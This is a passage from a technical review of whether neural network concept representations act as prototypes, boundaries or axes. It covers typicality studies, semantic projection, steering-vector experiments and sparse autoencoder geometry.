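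For the prototype rule, Xu and colleagues removed one concept at a time, computed the centroid of each category from the rest, and assigned the concept to the most similar centroid. The exemplar rule compares the concept x with every remaining member e of a category K and averages the results:

support(K) = (1/|K|) Σ exp(−β·d(x, e)),

where |K| is the number of members and the distance d is 1 minus the similarity. The constant β determines how quickly a member's influence fades with distance. Over 962 concepts in 23 categories, the prototype rule was right for 90.87% and the exemplar rule for 87.46%, a difference of about 33 concepts. With an older set of THINGS categories the figures were 92.37% and 88.63%.

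Xu and colleagues tried values of β from one millionth to ten thousand and kept the best, which was 100. This tuning gave the exemplar rule an advantage, but it still lost. With β at 100, a member whose similarity to x is higher by 0.05 gets about 150 times the weight, so the few closest members almost entirely determine the result. When β is close to zero, all members count nearly equally, and the rule picks the category with the smallest average distance, which is close to a prototype rule but not quite the same. If similarity is the cosine and all members are scaled to length 1, the average similarity to a category's members equals the similarity to their centroid multiplied by the centroid's length. Scattered categories have shorter centroids, which puts them at a disadvantage. A gap of three or four points may therefore be due partly to such details, as well as to the difference between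 comparing x with an average and comparing it with stored examples.

The result shows that plain centroids can work well in a language model, although Xiong's mean baseline might suggest otherwise. The tasks differ in many ways, including the measure of similarity. Xu and colleagues mainly used a rank correlation, which compares the order of the coordinates in two activations and so prevents a few huge values from dominating.

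They also left out concepts that belong to several categories, categories that are part of others, and categories with fewer than 10 members. These exclusions made the categories easier to tell apart and removed many of the borderline cases on which theories of concepts are most likely to disagree.

*Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) made a similar comparison with images and included a linear probe. A small version of DINOv2 turned photographs of animals and vehicles into activations. Three learners received five examples for each of three invented words. One learner stored the centroid of each word's examples, one stored the examples, and one fitted a logistic regression. In the simplest condition, each word stood for one category, such as frogs. In the others, it stood for two categories whose centroids were near each other, moderately far apart or very far apart.

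Vera tested the words through naming and retrieval. In naming, the learner saw a new picture and chose a word. In retrieval, it received a word and chose a picture from a pool. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its retrieval results are for a hard pool of visually similar pictures.

| A word stands for | Naming: centroid | Naming: examples | Naming: regression | Retrieval: centroid | Retrieval: examples | Retrieval: regression |
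|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 94.3 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 46.5 | 49.7 | 61.6 |
| Two near categories | 84.7 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 30.6 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| Two moderately distant ones | 65.4 | 65.0 | 64.1 | 27.4 | 34.1 | 38.7 |
| Two very distant ones | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 30.4 | 35.2 | 40.4 |

The three learners' naming accuracies are within two points of each other in every row, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. For the centroid and the regression, this similarity is expected from the algebra. The regression's advantage over a centroid would come from learning how the activations vary together, but it has little chance to learn this from 15 examples in hundreds of dimensions.

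The exemplar learner's decline is more surprising. A word for two distant categories has its examples in two separate clumps, and its centroid lies between them. Storing the examples should work better here than averaging them into a centroid, but both learners dropped to 53% (chance is 33%). With five examples, each clump has only two or three, which is perhaps too few.

Vera measured the distance between categories in the same space that the learners used, which might have produced part of the decline. A second experiment, with 100 pairs of categories from a larger image set, separated distance in DINOv2 from distance in WordNet's hierarchy of meanings. Naming was about 88% correct for pairs that were close in DINOv2 and 82% for pairs that were far apart, whether or not they were related in meaning. For this network, how easily a word can be attached to a category therefore depends on where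 the members lie in activation space, and hardly at all on whether they are taxonomically related.

The learners do differ on retrieval. Stored examples scored 3 to 7 points higher than the centroid in every row, and the regression scored higher than both. The learners' rules may explain the difference. The centroid learner names a picture by comparing its similarity to three centroids, which amounts to drawing boundaries between them. To retrieve a picture for "slithy", it uses only similarity to the "slithy" centroid, so it can choose a picture that is even closer to the "vorpal" centroid. The regression's score for "slithy" already includes the contrast with the other words.

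The hard pool may exaggerate the difference, though, because Vera filled it with wrong pictures chosen to be close to the right ones in DINOv2's activation space. This handicaps any learner that relies on closeness in that space.

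## Comparisons with human typicality judgments

A prototype and a boundary can give every item the same label, so accuracy often can't show which one a learner uses. They can still imply different rankings of the members of a category. People readily rate some members as better examples than others, such as a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. Researchers can therefore compute a score for each item from a network's vectors and check whether the scores order the items as the ratings do. They usually report Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when they have no relation and −1 when one reverses the other.

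If a concept vector is a prototype, items farther from it should be less typical. If the vector is only the perpendicular to a boundary, distance from the boundary need not predict typicality. A correlation between typicality and either distance is weak evidence, because the predictions overlap. Suppose the boundary of "bird" is at 0 on a line and the centroid of the birds is at 3. A robin at 3 is closer to the centroid than a penguin at 1 and farther from the boundary, so both distances rank the robin as more typical. Only birds beyond the centroid can distinguish the two accounts. An eagle at 5 is as far from the centroid as the penguin, so distance from the centroid ranks it below the robin, while distance from the boundary ranks it above.

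### Three ways to score an item

Studies of typicality have used three different scores and don't always distinguish between them: cosine similarity to the vector for the category word, distance from the centroid of the category's members, and projection onto the direction from the centroid of non-members to the centroid of members. Suppose an activation space has two dimensions, with a penguin at (1, 1), a robin at (3, 1) and an eagle at (5, 1). The vector for the word "bird" is (2, 2), and the centroid of the non-birds is (0, 1). The best example of a bird is then the penguin by cosine similarity, the robin by distance from the birds' centroid, and the eagle by projection.

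| Score | Penguin | Robin | Eagle | Best example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the vector for "bird" | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 | Penguin |
| Distance to the centroid of the birds, (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | Robin |
| Projection on the difference of means, (3, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 | Eagle |

Only the distance to the centroid directly tests whether typical members are central. The projection tests whether typicality increases along an axis. Similarity to the name is the easiest score to compute because it needs no list of members, but using it assumes that a network represents the word "bird" where a typical bird would lie. That assumption may well be wrong, because the word's vector also reflects its grammar, its other meanings and how general it is.

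### Agreement on membership and on typicality

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models, of up to 72 billion parameters, with three classic sets of human ratings. Rosch collected two of them, one with 48 items in eight categories and a later one with 552 items in ten. The third, from *Natural categories*, has 449 items in 18 categories. The study also included GloVe and a similar older system, Word2Vec, for comparison.

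To measure agreement on membership, they grouped each model's vectors with k-means, which finds a chosen number of centers and assigns every item to the nearest one. They then compared the groups with the human categories using a measure that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.45 with their input vectors, the fixed word vectors that enter the first layer, and about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. An appendix table reports much lower scores for the input vectors, 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and under 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B, which are hard to reconcile with the average in the main text.

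Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories. However, k-means assigns each item to the cluster with the nearest center, so the agreement between these clusters and human categories is as consistent with prototypes as with boundaries.

Agreement on typicality was weaker. The table shows ρ for some of the models, first with the input vectors and then at the layer where the model's groups best matched the human categories. Word2Vec has no layers, so it has only one set of results.

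| Model | Input: Rosch 1973 | Input: Rosch 1975 | Input: *Natural categories* | Layer: Rosch 1973 | Layer: Rosch 1975 | Layer: *Natural categories* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 | | | |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.14 | 0.09 | −0.10 |
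| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The paper describes its score inconsistently, and the implications for prototypes depend on which description is right. The main text describes the score as the cosine between an item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". The captions of the results tables describe it as the cosine between an item and a centroid. If the captions are right, the low correlations count against the idea that typical members lie near the middle of their category. If the main text is right, the results show only that the vector for "bird" poorly predicts which birds are typical, and the centroid might predict typicality much better.

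The captions also state that a higher human rating means a less typical item and that a higher cosine means a more central one. On these scales, the positive correlations would mean that more typical items lie farther from the centre. But Shani and colleagues treat positive values as agreement with people, so they presumably reversed one of the scales.

The way they combined the categories may also have lowered the correlations. Their tables list a correlation of 0.084 on Rosch's 1975 ratings as statistically significant, which would require about 550 items. This suggests that they pooled the items from all ten categories. Suppose the cosines with the category name are 0.6 for robin, 0.5 for penguin, 0.4 for chair and 0.3 for vase, and people rate robins and chairs as equally typical and penguins and vases as equally atypical. The model orders both the birds and the furniture perfectly, but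 ρ across all four items is only 0.45 because the birds have higher cosines overall. A penguin's similarity to "bird" has to be compared with a robin's, because comparing it with a chair's similarity to "furniture" adds noise.

### Word senses and disagreement between people

Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*, computed the correlation separately for each category and then averaged the results. They used the base version of BERT, Rosch's 1975 ratings from American participants, and newer ratings from younger and older British adults. They scored each word by its similarity to the category's name, but they took the vectors from Wikipedia sentences, so BERT had processed each word in context.

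Averaging a word's vectors over many sentences gave correlations of 0.43 with the judgments of the younger British adults, 0.41 with those of the older ones and 0.30 with those of Rosch's participants. This average mixes a word's different meanings, such as orange the fruit and orange the color, so Renner and colleagues split each word's vectors into clusters. They then compared the item's clusters with the category's and used the most similar pair. The correlations rose to 0.47, 0.45 and 0.39. The gain was largest, about 0.2, for tools, the category whose name had the most meanings. For each method they reported the best of BERT's layers, which probably inflates the correlations a little.

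These correlations are closer to the achievable maximum than they seem, because people also disagree with each other. Rosch's ratings correlated at only 0.66 with those of the younger British adults and 0.57 with those of the older ones, so even a model that matched Rosch's ratings perfectly would correlate at only about 0.6 with the British ratings. The two British age groups agreed more, with a correlation of 0.86, so a model could still match the British ratings more closely.

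Some of the agreement may come from familiarity. Word frequency on Wikipedia correlated at 0.32 with the younger British adults' ratings, but at only 0.06 with Rosch's. BERT's vectors also lack some information relevant to typicality. When Renner and colleagues combined them with a score based on WordNet and word frequency, the correlations rose to between 0.53 and 0.55.

### Typicality in a model's output

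Another approach is to study what a model predicts, without choosing a vector to represent the category. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) measured how likely models were to complete sentences such as "A robin is a" with the correct category, "bird", for 565 items that Rosch's participants had rated for typicality. People confirm such sentences faster for typical members, so a model with human-like categories should give the correct category a higher probability for those members.

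The correlations with the ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41 across models such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Larger models generally did better, but a simple program that predicts words from counts of sequences of up to five words did almost as well as some of the smaller networks. Part of the effect may come from how often people write phrases like "a robin is a bird", rather than from any structure in the category.

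Misra and colleagues also tested inference. People are more willing to extend an unfamiliar property to all birds after learning that robins have it than after learning that penguins have it. The researchers invented properties such as "can dax" and measured how probable "All birds can dax" became after "Robins can dax". The models often repeated the property regardless of the category, so the researchers estimated this tendency with mismatched categories such as fruits and corrected for it. The remaining effect of typicality was again modest.

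*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2023) repeated the sentence test with 50 variants of each model, made by randomly switching off about 10% of its neurons. Across all items, the correlations were lower than for the unmodified models, so testing a single model seems to exaggerate the effect. Within individual categories, nearly all the correlations were still significant. For categories whose members appeared often in BERT's training data, typicality explained up to about 20% of the variation in probability.

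The largest model Misra and colleagues tested had 355 million parameters, so their results are weak evidence about how current models behave. Shani and colleagues examined much larger models, but they measured input vectors instead of predictions. Input vectors don't reflect any of the processing a model does when it reads a sentence, so the low correlations for Llama and Gemma don't contradict Misra and colleagues' finding that larger models did better.

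A high probability for "bird" is consistent with the concept being represented as either an axis or a prototype. The probability can rise when the output-layer activation moves farther along the weight vector for "bird" or when it moves closer to the activation for a typical bird.

### Prototype models of human choices

Researchers can also use a network's activations as the input to a psychological model and fit that model to human choices. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) did this with photographs from ten categories. It compared psychological models that used several kinds of image representations, including some from deep networks. Rich representations combined with flexible psychological models predicted human choices best, and simple prototype models did well in these high-dimensional spaces. Bennett and Gobet cite this large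 study as evidence against the usual advantage of exemplar models.

The result makes it plausible that averages of network activations can predict how people categorize. It doesn't show that people or networks use prototypes instead of boundaries, even though the data include how often people chose each category. In one common prototype model, the probability of choosing category c for image x is

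P(c) = exp(−β|x − m_c|²) / Σ exp(−β|x − m_j|²),

where m_c is the prototype of c, the sum runs over all categories j, and β controls how sharply people distinguish between them. The |x|² terms cancel, as they do when a program picks the nearer of two centroids, so this model is equivalent to an ordinary softmax layer with flat boundaries. The two models predict the same choice probabilities for every image. Ratings of typicality could still separate them, because people may be certain that an image shows a bird and yet consider it a poor example.

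*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* mentions earlier work in which image networks also had some success predicting human judgments of typicality and similarity. Predictions of human behaviour improved when researchers reweighted the network's representations to fit it. If people weight dimensions differently from a network, straight-line distance to a centroid could correlate poorly with typicality ratings even when the category has a prototype.

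### Projection onto features

Concept directions do better when people rate a feature, such as size or sweetness, instead of how typical something is. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, describe the usual method. One averages the vectors of a few words at each end of a scale and subtracts one average from the other. For size, this might be

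v = average("large", "big", "huge") − average("small", "little", "tiny").

The dot product of the size direction v with the vector for "elephant" estimates an elephant's size. Grand and colleagues called this method semantic projection in 2022 and used it to recover people's knowledge of several features of objects from word embeddings. Xu and colleagues later used LLaMA3-70B representations to predict human ratings for 52 category-feature pairs, but the predictions differed from human judgments on some visual features.

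Semantic projection takes the difference between the means of two extremes, such as large and small, whereas a concept direction usually contrasts members with non-members. Typical members therefore need not score highest in semantic projection. A typical animal is neither very large nor very small, so it should fall near the middle of the size direction. Predicting size successfully shows that a network has an axis for size, but not that it has one for "animal".

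The choice of example words also affects what a direction represents. Kumar and colleagues point out that if banana is the only example of a sweet food, the direction may represent yellowness instead of sweetness, or both. They avoid examples by turning a description into a vector. To estimate how sweet a banana is, they take the product of the vectors for "food item banana" and "a very sweet food", and they call the second vector a prototype.

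With Llama 3 8B as originally trained, this method identified which of two foods had more of a taste, such as sweetness or bitterness, only 53.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The vectors for the descriptions were in a different part of the space from those for the foods. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the model further on 123 properties, such as "long river". For each property, they pulled the description's vector towards the centroid of seven examples, such as the Nile and the Amazon, and away from descriptions such as "short river". Accuracy rose to 72.4%, although the training data did not focus on perceptual properties such as taste. The model had probably already learned much about how foods taste, and the extra training made that knowledge accessible through the descriptions.

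A version with some additional training on rankings gave sweetness scores that correlated at 0.75 with average human ratings of 590 foods. It was most accurate at the extremes, and scored almost all of the sweetest foods as sweet, with chestnut purée as an exception. But it overestimated the sweetness of coffee with sugar and underestimated that of cola.

Whether a vector is a prototype or an extreme depends partly on the category it is compared with. The training places descriptions like "a very sweet food" near the average of their examples, so this vector should lie near the middle of the very sweet foods, but it lies at one end of foods in general.

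Kumar and colleagues scale all the vectors to length 1, so the score is highest at the description's vector and falls in every direction from there. A food sweeter than the "very sweet food" point could get a lower score than cake. They tested only whether the scores ordered foods correctly and how well they matched the ratings, not whether the scores peaked. The good results are therefore compatible with both an axis along which sweetness increases without limit and a point that represents extreme sweetness.

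### Central tendency and ideals

Psychologists have found that the best example of a category is sometimes an extreme too. Lawrence Barsalou studied categories that serve a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. He found that people's typicality ratings depend on how close a member is to an ideal, the value that would serve the goal best, as well as how close it is to the average. For diet foods, the ideal is zero calories. Few foods have none, so an ideal can be rare or even missing among a category's members.

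Barsalou's *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985) reported an experiment in which both a category's average and its ideal had a causal effect on typicality. Their importance for the same category could change with context. People's familiarity with an item did not predict its typicality. Later research found that ideals also affect typicality in common categories and social ones, so the effect is not limited to categories that people construct around goals.

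A concept direction with no natural end resembles an ideal more than a central prototype. If the direction for "diet food" leads towards fewer calories, the food with the fewest calories gets the highest score, not the average diet food. The resemblance is imperfect because calories stop at zero, while the direction continues beyond any possible food. An ideal with a definite value is closer to what Fel and colleagues call an archetype, because it is an extreme point and not an unlimited axis.

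Barsalou (1983) describes graded structure as a continuum from prototypical members through unclear cases to prototypical nonmembers. A linear score is comparable because it also continues past the category boundary, so it can rank non-birds by how clearly they are not birds. But distance from a bird prototype can rank non-birds too, so the continuum is not evidence for an ideal over an average.

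The results for semantic projection and for sweetness fit the ideal reading best, because vectors pointing toward an extreme predicted human ratings. In those studies, however, people rated how large or sweet something was rather than how typical it was. The best example of a sweet food may be the sweetest one, but it is much less clear what an ideal bird would be. The weak correlations that Shani and colleagues found could also fit this reading if they did measure distance to the centroid, but pooled categories and mixed word senses could also explain them. Xu and colleagues successfully categorized objects by their nearest centroid, but that result concerns membership, and a centroid can identify members well even if the best examples lie elsewhere.

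None of these studies compared an average with an ideal directly on a model's activations, and there seems to be no published test of this kind. It would not be hard to run. For each member of a category, one could measure its activation x and fit its human typicality rating with

typicality = a + b(w·x) − c|x − m|²,

where m is the centroid of the category and w is the concept direction, scaled to length 1. If typical members are central, c is positive and b is close to zero. If typicality increases along an unlimited axis, b is positive and c is close to zero. If both are positive, the ratings peak at the point

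m + (b/2c)w,

which lies a distance of b/2c beyond the centroid. With b = 4 and c = 1, for example, the best example would be 2 units past the average member. Diet foods would make a good first case, because Barsalou's work already predicts which way the peak should shift. The test would need enough members beyond the centroid, since the others become more typical in the same direction on either account.

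## Experiments that move activations towards a concept

Human ratings are not the only way to find out whether a concept peaks at a point. An experimenter can also change an activation while the network runs and see whether the output expresses the concept more strongly, which researchers call steering. One common method adds a multiple of a concept vector v to the activation x:

x + t·v

Another moves the activation part of the way to a location, such as the centroid m of a set of examples:

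(1 − a)x + a·m

The second method has a natural stopping point at a = 1, where the activation reaches the centroid, but nothing in the first method's formula makes t = 3 a better choice than t = 30.

Adding v and moving towards m also differ in what they preserve. Suppose v and m are both (2, 0), and x is (0, 1), where the second coordinate records something unrelated, such as whether the text is in French. Adding v gives (2, 1), which still records that the text is in French. Moving all the way to m gives (2, 0) from any starting point, so the activation loses all its information about the input. Moving halfway gives (1, 0.5), which halves the second coordinate.

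The three readings of a concept vector predict different effects as the push grows:

| Reading | Adding more and more of v | Moving towards m and then past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype at m | The concept strengthens until the activation has passed the prototype, then weakens | It strengthens until a = 1, then weakens |
| Region behind a flat boundary | The concept appears when the activation crosses the boundary, then stays the same | The same |
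| Axis | The concept strengthens without limit | It keeps strengthening beyond a = 1 |

None of the readings predicts that the concept will weaken between a = 0 and a = 1. Even successful steering in this range therefore can't distinguish them, so an experiment needs to push activations past the centroid.

A concept that fades under a large push need not have a prototype, though. Overshooting produces activations that never occurred in training, so the network may output garbled text whatever shape the concept has. A plateau is also ambiguous, because many language models rescale each activation to a standard length before the next layer uses it. Once t is large, x + t·v points almost exactly along v, and increasing t further changes little even if the concept is an axis.

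### Adding the same vector to every input

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the additive method on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour. A question about honesty might ask whether the sky is often blue. For each behaviour, they computed a difference of means from 250 questions at the thirteenth layer of Llama 2 7B and added it while the model answered 500 other questions. They measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the two answers.

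The average shift was in the intended direction, but the preference moved the other way for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

This is hard to explain if the later layers determine the behaviour from a single linear score, w·x. Adding v changes that score by the same amount, w·v, for every input, so a vector that helps on average would help every time. Some computation between the thirteenth layer and the answer must therefore make the effect of adding v depend on the starting activation.

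A prototype would produce such reversals, but only for certain inputs. Adding the full difference of means, m₁ − m₀, to an activation x moves it closer to m₁ only if x began closer to m₀ than to m₁. If x began closer to m₁, it overshoots and ends up farther away. If the model judged a behaviour by closeness to m₁ alone, the reversals should therefore be concentrated among questions where the model already leaned towards the behaviour.

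Braun and colleagues explain the failures differently. For each question, they subtract the activation with the other answer from the activation with the matching answer, then average these differences to get the steering vector. When the individual differences pointed in similar directions, steering was stronger and reversals were rarer. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the differences pointed in scattered directions, some nearly perpendicular to the average. Steering also worked better when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the line between their means. The longer version of this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a constant shift is too simple to match how the model represents many of these behaviours.

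They also computed vectors for the same behaviour from seven prompt formats, for example with or without worked examples. The vectors steered about equally well, but their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The two least similar vectors were almost perpendicular, so it would be odd to call either one the direction of the behaviour. Such different vectors can have equal effects if the model responds to a boundary or a score. For example, if the score is the dot product with w = (1, 1), adding (2, 0) or (0, 2) raises it by the same amount. A steering effect therefore shows that a vector has a component along something the model uses, but the rest of the vector may be incidental.

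Even when a push works, its effect may stop growing in proportion quite early. The forum post *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* measured this on eight small language models, using changes in the model's prediction loss. For a small push t along a direction such as "this is about food", the change is approximately

g·t + ½h·t² + ⅙k·t³,

where g is the slope of the loss along the direction, h its curvature and k its third derivative. The linear account holds while the last two terms are small beside the first. The author solved for the push at which they reach half its size, and found that this predicted the measured limit moderately well, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.80. At a multiplier of 1, a common choice, the effect had already stopped being proportional for 92% of inputs in the typical case. This counts against a simple axis at ordinary strengths. It isn't evidence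 for a prototype, because the loss can bend for many reasons and the test did not track whether the text was more or less about food.

### Which vector to add

The algebra of patterns and filters suggests steering with the difference of means and detecting with a classifier's weights. Pahde and colleagues tested this on image networks, using concepts they had put into the images themselves so that they knew the right answer. They added a timestamp to some skin photographs, brightened some hand X-rays, and generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as the wings or the beak. For every picture, they could compare the activations with and without the concept.

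The difference of means came closer to these true changes than the classifier's weights did, although the weights were better at separating the two sets of pictures. The first result is expected, because the average of the true changes equals the difference of means if the concept occurs independently of everything else in the picture.

Their tests of practical uses are more informative. To classify the cartoon birds, a network has to rely on the part that defines each class, so a sensitivity test should always detect that reliance. It always did in three networks when it used the difference of means, but in only one of the three when it used the classifiers' weights.

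They also retrained networks to ignore the timestamp, by penalising sensitivity of the output to small changes along the vector. In one network, the share of the evidence that came from the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but no lower than 54% with any classifier's vector. In another, the difference of means raised accuracy on pictures that all carried a timestamp from 54% to 73%, compared with 60% for the best classifier, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%. For brightness in the same network, one classifier did better than the difference of means.

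These tests use gradients, so they concern very small movements. They are good evidence that the difference of means describes how activations change when a concept appears, but they don't show whether that change moves activations towards a prototype or only across a category boundary.

In language models, the methods don't divide between detection and steering in the same way. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both tasks on a large set of concepts. Difference of means was among the best methods for detection, where theory would favour a classifier that accounts for correlated noise. A likely reason is that such a classifier has to estimate the noise in thousands of dimensions, often from few examples. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by further training of the model, so a vector that is excellent for detecting a concept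 can still be mediocre for producing it.

SAE features were not competitive at either task in Wu and colleagues' comparison. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a partial rebuttal, found that carefully selected and correctly labelled SAE features can steer about as well as a standard method of light retraining. Part of the earlier failure may therefore have come from using features whose labels didn't match their effects. This mismatch can easily happen because an SAE uses different vectors to recognise a concept and to write it into the activations.

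### The geometry that SAEs assume

In an ordinary SAE, the encoder computes each feature's coefficient as

z = max(0, w·x + b)

and the decoder adds z·d to the reconstruction. The feature is on wherever w·x + b is positive, which is a half-space. A feature's label comes from the inputs that switch it on, so it describes the half-space, whereas steering adds d. The two vectors have the roles of filter and pattern, and nothing forces them to be parallel.

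Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Projecting Assumptions* which shapes of concept each kind of SAE can isolate with one feature. An ordinary SAE can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from all the others, and the same is true of JumpReLU, a variant with a jump at the threshold. A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero. If we ignore the constants b, doubling an activation doubles every score and doesn't change which are highest, so a TopK SAE separates concepts by angle. It also uses the same number of features for every input, as if all concepts had the same number of dimensions.

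They then designed a type that measures distance, called SpaDE. Each feature i has a prototype pᵢ in activation space, and the coefficients are

z = sparsemax(−λ|x − p₁|², −λ|x − p₂|², …)

where λ sets how sharply the features compete. Sparsemax turns a list of scores into the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, which makes many of them exactly zero.

SpaDE sounds like prototype theory in its pure form, but the algebra of the two-centroid classifier applies here too. Sparsemax depends only on differences between scores, so |x|² cancels. Feature i is on exactly when

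Σ max(0, λ|x − pᵢ|² − λ|x − pⱼ|²) < 1,

where the sum runs over all prototypes j. Every difference inside the sum is linear in x, so the region where a feature is on is convex. It is a Voronoi cell with its borders pushed outwards a little, so that neighbours overlap. Each feature therefore has a prototype and a convex region, as concepts do in Gärdenfors's theory.

The coefficient still doesn't measure typicality. If two prototypes lie on a line at 0 and 2, and λ = 0.5, the first feature's coefficient is 1 for x ≤ 0.5 and 1.5 − x between x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. A point at −100 therefore gets the same coefficient as the prototype at 0. A feature's region is bounded on all sides only if other features surround it.

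This is enough to help with concepts that are surrounded by others. Hindupur and colleagues generated clusters of points in a plane, some of them near the origin and surrounded by other clusters. Any half-space that contains one of these inner clusters also contains parts of the clusters around it. For one inner cluster, the best ordinary and JumpReLU features reached an F1 score of at most 0.5, while SpaDE scored 1. With clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK reconstructed a cluster well only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

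Those results follow from the design of the data, so the tests on trained networks are more informative. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had a feature for each part of speech that matched it perfectly, and the half-space types did not. In DINOv2, with pictures from ten ImageNet classes, SpaDE's best features had the highest scores in every class and were perfect for a few, including French horns and English springer spaniels. This suggests that these classes form compact groups that one distance-based feature can capture. Flat boundaries might also separate them, because an SAE trains without labels and may miss a half-space that exists. The concepts in these tests also exclude one another, which suits features that compete. Hindupur and colleagues warn that SpaDE can split a concept into overly specific cases, and it split one of the artificial clusters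 in two.

### Regions with a centre and local directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, gave locations an even larger role. They described all the activations at a layer as a collection of Gaussian regions. An activation in region k is

x = m_k + W_k·z + noise,

where m_k is the region's centroid, the columns of W_k are ten local directions, and z gives the position along them. The full model, a mixture of factor analysers, adds up the Gaussian densities of all the regions. An activation belongs mostly to the region that makes it most probable, taking into account how common the region is. Since each region has its own spread, the borders between regions can curve, and a region need not be convex.

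They fitted models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as film genres. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number grew, but most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000. Gemma therefore seems to group activations more by word, and Llama more by meaning.

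In this case, the centroid's location appears to represent the general concept of film genre, and the local directions appear to represent more specific concepts within it. Moving an activation towards the centroid made words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "fantasy" more likely. Adding one local direction favoured "fantasy", "tale" and "realms", and adding another favoured "sitcom", "television" and "show".

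Some concepts are broader than any single region. For example, one group of neighbouring regions covered emotions, with separate regions for happiness and surprise. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the models with 8,000 regions and asked a language model whether each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%. The rate for randomly paired regions would make these figures easier to interpret. If nearby regions do tend to share a theme, a concept like emotion has several centres, and the average of all emotional activations may fall between them, where no particular emotion lies. Such a concept would be closer to a set of small prototypes than to a single prototype or direction.

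### Are centroids enough?

Shafran and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these parts in its computation. In one benchmark, the experimenter takes the part of an activation that supposedly encodes, for example, a city's country, and replaces it with the same part from another city's activation. If the method has found the right part, the model's answers about the country change to match the other city, and its other answers stay the same. A second benchmark makes the same kind of swap for the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Shafran and colleagues fitted smaller models for these tests, with 25 to 250 regions.

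They ran the tests on Gemma with the full model and with centroids alone. They also tried a single set of directions for the whole space, without any regions:

| Variable in Gemma-2-2B | Centroids and local directions | Centroids only | One global set of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86% | 86% | about the same |
| Language | 64% | 64% | about the same |
| Country | 60% | 59% | about the same |
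| Position of the answer | 80% | 39% | 35% |

For the geographical variables, the test doesn't favour either locations or directions, because both can describe the structure. Centroids were sufficient, so knowing which region an activation lies in was as good as knowing its exact position. But the global directions did just as well without any centroids to choose from.

The result is clearer for the position of the answer. Neither centroids nor global directions came close to the 80% that the two kinds of information achieved together. The relevant direction apparently differs between regions, so one must know where an activation is to interpret its movement. However, the global version also had far fewer directions in total, which may explain part of the gap.

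### Steering towards centroids

Shafran and colleagues then steered the two models with 250 centroids or features per layer. They prompted each model with "I think that", and another language model rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. Each concept's score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best of 15 steering strengths. A harmonic mean is low if either rating is low, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat one word endlessly.

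Moving activations towards centroids scored higher than adding SAE features or differences of means in most settings. It roughly doubled the median score in Gemma and raised it by about a third in Llama, except at Llama's earlier layer. The scores were higher because the text expressed the concept more strongly, though it was somewhat less fluent. At Gemma's later layer, fluency averaged 0.86 for the model with 32,000 regions and 1.00 for SAE features. Prompting scored higher than moving towards centroids, as did ReFT-r1, a method by Wu and colleagues that learns a steering vector from labelled examples.

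Each centroid's target was the theme of its own region, while each SAE feature's target was its published description. If regions tend to have broader themes than SAE features, their concepts are easier to express in a short continuation. The prompt "I think that" also suits centroid steering, because moving halfway to a centroid removes half of what the activation held about the input, and this input contains very little to lose. A long and specific prompt would be a harder test.

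There is also the question of whether the gain comes from the vector or from the operation, since the main comparison changed both. Shafran and colleagues swapped the operations for 100 centroids and 100 SAE features at Gemma's later layer:

| Vector | Moving towards it | Adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.24 | 0.124 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.195 |

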